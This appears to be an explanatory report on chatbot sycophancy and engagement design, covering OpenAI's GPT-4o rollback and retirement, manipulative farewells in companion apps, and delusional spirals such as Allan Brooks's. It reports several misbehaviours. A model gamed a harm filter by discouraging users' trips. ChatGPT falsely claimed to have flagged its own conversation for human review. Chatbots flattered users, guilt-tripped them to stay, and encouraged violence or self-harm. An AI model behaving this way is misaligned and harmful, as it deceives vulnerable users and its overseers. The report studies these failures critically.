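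The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filtering model was worse at recognising this as harmful.

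The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers had instructed to reward bad advice, so the results cannot show how often this happens with a commercial chatbot. The effect also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so it is probably not a quirk of one small model. GPT-4o's memory could in principle supply the kind of personal clues that the experimental model used. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company did not report that GPT-4o had singled out susceptible users.

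### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some volunteers try new models early and publish known limitations even for minor updates. In its first post, it had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch advice that goes wrong within weeks, but it would miss some problems, because a person can be content for years with a chatbot that always takes her side.

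The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, because editing a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training. On the company's test of prompts designed to draw out flattery, GPT-4o scored 14.5%, GPT-5's fast model 5.2% and its slower reasoning model 4.0%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, compared with GPT-4o, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

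The figures from real traffic are more persuasive because they do not depend on prompts chosen to provoke the failure. But they are relative, so they do not show how many flattering replies remained. Training on a sycophancy score and then reporting one is also a problem, because a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognises. The booking experiment went wrong in much the same way. A test built by people who had no part in the training would help to rule this out.

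OpenAI's results for its 2026 models are only indirect evidence about flattery. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test of how well models follow the whole Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy among many other things. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, GPT-5.3 Instant on 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule, so a model could score well overall and still flatter. The researchers advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They wrote the test for the current rules, which have changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

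Other tests cover the most serious cases. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. It later added longer versions in which a simulated user keeps responding to the model. On these, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests measure whether replies break OpenAI's safety rules, so they may miss ordinary flattery, such as calling a hopeless business plan brilliant.

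In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported on OpenAI's efforts to stop ChatGPT from being a yes-man. The article, *Egy korszak véget ér*, still relied on the GPT-5 results from August 2025, which are a poor guide to models released a year later.

Evidence from outside the company is mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Губайловский's article for the Russian site TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

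The Stanford and OpenAI findings can both be true, because one company's models can improve while models in general get worse. Stanford and OpenAI may also have measured different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy in their review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. None took account of how people perceive the replies. A model that has learned to hold on to a correct answer about rice production may still side with every user who complains about an ex-wife.

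### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post includes the weights of the reward signals or a comparison of versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, offered a different explanation. He wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The two explanations are compatible. Changing the system prompt on Sunday night relieved much of the problem, which suggests that the prompt had some influence. But OpenAI still withdrew the model, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the prompt was the only cause.

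Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot explain why chatbots flatter in general. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested in 2023, which came from three companies. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025. GPT-4o also continued to flatter users after OpenAI rolled back the faulty update. In August 2025, months later, the version then in use scored nearly three times as high on sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) in the week of the rollback saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

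Newer research supports the idea that companies train the habit into their models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different points in training. Models fresh from pre-training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected. Every post-trained model did so at least sometimes, and when the objection named an alternative answer, most of them gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. Post-training involves more than ratings, so the finding does not show that ratings are the cause. The team also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

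*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out the same gap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. Most evidence that it increases sycophancy comes from observing models before and after training, so it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward signal, the method that adjusts the model to it, or the combination.

The thumbs reward is therefore a plausible explanation for why the model's existing flattery suddenly increased in April 2025. OpenAI could test this by retraining the April version once without the thumbs signal, once without the memory changes and once without the fresher data, then scoring each version with the sycophancy test it built for GPT-5. If flattery fell sharply only when the thumbs signal was removed, the early assessment would be largely right.

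## Keeping users in the conversation: companion apps and the retirement of GPT-4o

A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, but chatbot companies also track engagement metrics. A chatbot can raise these metrics by being useful or by making people reluctant to leave. Companion apps offer the clearest measurements of this reluctance, because many of their users say goodbye before leaving.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

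In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats in each of the other two sets. Among users who had sent many messages, the share was over half.

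The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two of them read all 1,200 and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
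- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of them. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one. PolyBuzz had the highest share at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). If Flourish is included, the overall share falls to 31%.

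The paper calls these "real farewells", although no person was trying to leave. The apps' replies were real and came after only four exchanges, so the tactics do not depend on a long relationship.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell chosen from a short list. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics found in the apps, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

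| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

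Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages and starts from a very low base of about one message for every four people. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants had not decided to leave on their own. The experiment therefore shows that such replies draw a response, but not how often they would change the mind of someone who had decided to leave.

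People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint of "one more thing" made them curious, while the other tactics made some of them angry enough to write back. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% softened their exit as they might with a person. One participant whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" asked, "Are you threatening me?" In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

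The needy and coercive replies made people want to abandon the app much more, but the hint did not, even though it kept them in the conversation longest. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to remove the needy and coercive replies and keep the hint.

### Features that bring people back

General chatbots share several other features with companion apps. Most are useful, but each can also increase use at some cost to accuracy.

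Memory means that a user doesn't have to explain her illness or her job again in each new chat. But the saved information is her own account, so a complaint about her husband in March may colour the advice she gets about him in June. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a better adviser, which would know nothing about her at first. Wu (2026) argues in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that another model is not necessarily a workable alternative for someone with long-established habits.

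Ending a reply with a question keeps the exchange going. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a man who told his AI companion that he felt down and then, after some kind words, that he felt better. The companion asked for more detail, including whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Some questions are necessary, because a chatbot can't give sensible advice about a marriage without asking about it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, therefore counts attempts to prolong a conversation only when they go beyond what the user asked for. One example is the cliffhanger, where the chatbot gives a worse answer by withholding information it could have given at once, so that the user will send another message.

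OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in longer conversations, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Earlier research reviewed by Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that giving a program a human-like persona, with a name, a steady character and apparent feelings, encourages people to treat it as a social partner. Such a persona also involves some fabrication, since a companion that says "I exist solely for you, remember?" is claiming a need it doesn't have. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that lines like this exploit people's urge to look after someone in distress, as well as their own wish for comfort.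 Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces the idea back to Tamagotchis, the electronic pets whose owners had to keep tending them. A companion cast as a devoted partner would also break character by telling the user that he had treated his sister badly.

Voice makes the persona more convincing. The advanced voice mode that OpenAI introduced in 2024 sighed and paused for breath, and early testers told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied users' well-being that autumn, voice made no difference to it. Voice may also make errors harder to catch, since a listener can't easily reread a spoken answer or check a quotation in it.

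Constant availability lets people keep asking until they hear what they want, although it doesn't make any single answer worse. Suppose a chatbot advises against resigning four times out of five. Someone who asks in five separate chats has a 67% chance of getting at least one reply in favour, and can stop there. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint.

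How much these features contribute to dependence is uncertain. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgment, in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. The signs appeared in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether memory, persona or any other feature of the apps caused these signs.

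### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days, from ChatGPT. OpenAI then discovered how attached some users were to a general chatbot. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period, that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and that old conversations opened in a version of the new model.

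Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that all paying users could select it again by 12 August, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

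In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o or any other model.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

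To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives a reason that the announcement left out. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The article also notes that the 0.1% could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and that OpenAI had made the model hard to choose. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for each new chat.

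Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own substitutes. But on 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that many users had grown used to.

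### Users who say the loss hurt them

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he learned of the retirement. He told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona Jayce had made her more confident. She feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement.

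Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from the first nine days after the launch of GPT-5. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said its removal without notice was a "huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be unusually upset, so the percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

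The distress was milder than when Replika removed erotic role play in 2023. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which users expressed sadness and longing for the old version after both changes, but Replika users expressed a greater sense of loss. In surveys, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a broader analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found immediate rises in anxiety, stress and suicide-related language in online communities. Posts can't establish how many people became ill, but they suggest that the harm went beyond annoyance at an update.

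The protest could be evidence that GPT-4o was good for people or that it had made them dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) leans towards dependence. It presents the campaign as a possible grief reaction and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Dependence does not explain the objections of people who had lost a working tool, and it does not refute Estrella, who may have been helped by the same validation that harmed someone else. Either way, a company that knows people are attached can reduce the harm by giving them longer to prepare. Platformer recommended at least several months, far more than OpenAI gave in 2026.

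### Usage figures and the dispute over motive

In early 2023, OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley told them this was controversial among colleagues, who had cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. Four employees said people who tried that month's flattering GPT-4o update in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. The staff whose "vibe check" raised doubts about the update had also found it too eager to keep the conversation going.

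Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

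Critics say these decisions put growth before safety. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Longreads quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user". Advertising adds to the suspicion because advertisers pay for users' attention. Windows Report's *OpenAI Cleans Up ChatGPT Lineup, Drops GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models* noted that OpenAI had recently introduced ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans.

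OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), posted three days before the launch of GPT-5, says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The post also announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign of usefulness, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe "for the long haul".

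The argument about subscriptions is partly right. A subscriber who sends five messages a day pays the same $20 as one who sends 500, and costs less to serve. OpenAI therefore has little reason to want long sessions from subscribers, but it does want them to renew, and people can renew out of attachment as well as because the chatbot is useful. They can return each day for either reason too. The flattering April update increased return visits, so a rise in daily returns does not by itself show that a chatbot is helping.

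Advertising explains less than critics suggest. ChatGPT began showing ads after the events of 2025, though the company may have anticipated them. In the farewell study, apps with ads were not consistently more manipulative than those without, though five commercial apps are too few to settle the question. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried ads and had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai also carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. Replika had no ads and used the tactics more than twice as often as Chai.

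### Deliberate design or by-product

De Freitas and colleagues do not know how the manipulative farewells arose. A developer may have instructed the chatbots to keep users talking. Training on ratings or usage may have favoured clingy replies without anyone intending it. Some of the lines may also come from the characters. The researchers chose popular ones on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character based on the possessive boyfriends of romantic fiction might well grab a user's arm in role-play.

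An outsider with access to the apps could test these explanations. Running the same model with and without its system prompt would show how much the instructions matter, and giving one character to several models would show how much of the behavior comes from the character's script. Comparing versions saved before and after each stage of training would show whether the tactics became more common when the developer began rewarding long or frequent conversations. To learn what the company intended, investigators would also need records showing the wording of the instructions, the weight given to each reward, and any messages in which staff discussed the farewells and decided to keep them.

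The available evidence suggests that users' dependence on GPT-4o was a by-product that OpenAI accepted. People involved in training the model told the Journal that OpenAI had used millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and that staff credited the model with large gains in daily users. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also favored answers that users liked. Nobody has produced an instruction to make users dependent, and OpenAI did replace the model with a less validating one. But it had released the April update despite its own testers' doubts.

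A designer's intent matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether a feature is harmful. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses an established definition of a dark pattern as an interface that steers people to the designer's benefit and at the expense of their welfare, whatever the designer intended. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If an app makes users feel guilty for leaving because its system prompt tells it to, the company can delete the instruction the same day. If the behavior comes from training, the company has to change what the training rewards and then test the new model on people who are trying to leave.

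## Allan Brooks and other users drawn into false beliefs

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario, Canada, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over roughly three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered mathematics that would change the world. The conversation ran to more than a million words, and Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Researchers call this a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user and chatbot build on each other's messages and reinforce a false belief.

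### From pi to code-breaking

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), an article in the magazine Toronto Life, follows Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT almost day by day. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and, after his marriage broke up in 2022, talk through his feelings. On 6 May he watched a video about the number pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the idea "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT told him "You've just pierced the veil" within 36 messages of his first question.

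Brooks pointed out that he had not finished high school, and ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were also enthusiastic, so the first outside opinions he got did not correct his false belief.

ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and proposed trying it on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. It guided Brooks through running computer code that he did not understand. The code ran on his laptop for hours, which must have made the work look like a real experiment. ChatGPT then falsely told him that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments.

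On 15 May, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America. Only one expert answered, and he soon stopped replying. On 17 May ChatGPT explained the silence by telling Brooks that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". He began checking the street through his curtains and looking for agents in the school drop-off line. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. The son who had watched the video with him cried and said "I hate pi" when Brooks tried to explain the discovery to him.

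Brooks had doubts throughout. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it said no. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, psychiatrists and researchers who wrote up the case, count more than fifty reassurances that the discovery was real. When Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother had said he seemed manic, with delusions of grandeur, it sent back a long message with a section on why he was not having such delusions.

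### The question that broke the belief

Brooks consulted Google's Gemini twice and got opposite answers. The first time, Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics worked, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". Brooks was in no state to notice the "if", and ChatGPT fully agreed with Gemini's reply.

On 24 May Brooks started a new chat with Gemini, having realised that his earlier prompts had been leading. He described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%" and suggested that the other chatbot was mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks showed this reply to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, and for half an hour he pasted each chatbot's messages into the other. ChatGPT then conceded and apologised.

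The main difference on 24 May was the way Brooks asked, although people often tell this as a story of one chatbot correcting another. Gemini had been just as encouraging the first time, when it also had none of ChatGPT's long history with him. A neutral question doesn't guarantee a sound answer, and chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, but someone in Brooks's position would do better to ask "What are the odds that this is wrong?" in a new chat than "Is this real?" in the old one.

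### The report that ChatGPT did not file

Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. Steven Adler (2025) shows in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, an article in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, that ChatGPT could not do any of this. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, some of them on safety, and he read the whole transcript. Nolan reports that Adler found ChatGPT's claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had given ChatGPT this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not.

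This fabrication was like the invented essay reviews, but more was at stake because a distressed man thought he had alerted someone and might have taken no further action.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. Adler writes that, after an automated exchange, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When Brooks protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he got a general message about chatbot errors. Milton quotes a later reply in which a staff member acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks has since sued OpenAI.

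Adler also ran the transcript through OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label each message for a particular behaviour. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Futurism. Adler concludes that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem but had not connected them to any system that would respond to it. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

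The percentages describe the conversation well, but they would need further work before they could reliably detect delusional spirals. A classifier for agreement does not check whether the user is right, so a patient tutor with a good student might also score highly. Spirals are also rare, which makes false alarms a problem. If one conversation in 1,000 is a spiral, and a classifier flags 90% of spirals and 5% of all other conversations, fewer than one in fifty of the flagged conversations would be spirals. OpenAI could not practically phone every flagged user, but it could show them a mild prompt. Adler recommends such nudges to encourage people to end a very long session and start a new one.

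### Nineteen users who reported harm

One transcript cannot show which parts of the Brooks case are typical. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages they could match to a model, most came from chats with GPT-4o. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of the chatbot's sentience.

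The researchers chose these people because they or their families reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore describes what happens in a spiral but cannot show how many users fall into one. Because it has no comparison group, it also cannot show that any of the behaviours it counts occur only in spirals.

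The team, which included a psychiatrist, read through logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A version of Gemini then scored every message against the codes. On a sample of 560 judgments, it agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

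More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure. The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 80%, but its chart and the summary by Moore and colleagues give the lower one. Even the lower figure probably overstates flattery, because it includes messages that summarised what the user had said to show understanding, which a good counsellor also does. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is a narrower and more telling measure. One told a user that his latest idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

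Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point and expressed affection for it, romantic or otherwise. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues note that this is a correlation. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

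The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives the encouragement rate as 17%, probably a mix-up with the discouragement rate.) These percentages are rough because they come from few messages and even fewer people, but some of the replies are alarming regardless. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he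 still wanted to.

Nolan describes the very similar case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to make the police shoot him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and only later ones urged him to get help. Police shot him dead that day when he charged at them with a knife. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which another user, Michael Lines, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he was Jesus and carried on after he said he feared he was delusional.

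### How a spiral builds

A claim to have overturned mathematics is unusual at the start of a chat, but after 200 pages in which the user and the chatbot have named the theory, tested it and alerted the authorities, the most likely continuation is another success. The model continues from its own earlier inventions, as it did with the invented essay reviews.

Users also contribute to their false beliefs. Brooks adopted ChatGPT's vocabulary, did the tasks it proposed and reported back, which gave it new material to build on. He also told it that he had always felt meant for something greater. A chatbot's memory feature can carry details like this into later chats, so opening a new one may not give users the fresh start they expect.

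Repeated reassurance can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a man gives his theory a 1% chance of being right. He assumes that a chatbot would confirm a true theory 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so each confirmation triples the odds that his theory is right. Five confirmations would raise his confidence from 1% to 71%, and ten would raise it above 99%. But if the chatbot confirms every theory, its answers carry no information, and he should still be at 1%. His only error is to think that the chatbot would usually have told him if he were wrong. Moore and colleagues cite a simulation study that also concludes that sycophancy can draw ideal reasoners into a spiral of false belief.

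People who have found a chatbot reliable in small things naturally make this assumption. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a former patient describing his own episode says that the chatbot is first useful in mundane ways, then upsets the person's view of the world, and finally convinces him that he is special. Brooks went through much the same sequence. He used the chatbot for recipes, then discussed pi with it, and it later compared him to Leonardo da Vinci.

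Other people would normally interrupt such a process, even if only by showing boredom. Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 users, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that chatbots tend to defer to users and extend conversations, and have no way to slow a conversation that is spiralling or refer an unstable person for help. He attributes this to how the models were built to be good assistants, not to malice.

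### Tests on newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tests other models on chat logs from 18 such users. The researchers cut the logs into 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, which GPT-5.1 scored for one of 16 behaviours. The researchers left that reply out of the conversation and moved on to the user's next real message, so every model was tested on the same conversations.

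| Share of replies with the behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Help or encouragement with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original chats look worst partly because the team picked passages where the chatbot had misbehaved. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, and it did much better when answering the same messages again. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

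Progress was uneven across the industry. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, produced delusional content in 32.3% of replies, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1% and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The reasoning from one version of Alibaba's Qwen included the excuse that the model was "alive" only within the story.

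A model can also fail users in danger without flattering them. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the test, at 9.9%, but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

The chatbots' replies got worse in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before a passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such an effect could come from the chatbot's own bad replies accumulating in the conversation. But after the researchers adjusted for this, an extra 100 messages still raised GPT-5.4's delusional content by about four percentage points. Brooks's conversation was many times longer than any of these, and the test did not include memory of other chats. It also did not cover GPT-6 Astra or the other models released since.

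DelusionEval tested models through the API that developers use, as almost all such tests do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Princeton University, checked whether the app that people use behaves the same way. The language model Kimi K2 played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or a pseudoscientific idea. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and software sent messages to the corresponding models through the API. Each of 14 opening scenarios was run on two models by both routes, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

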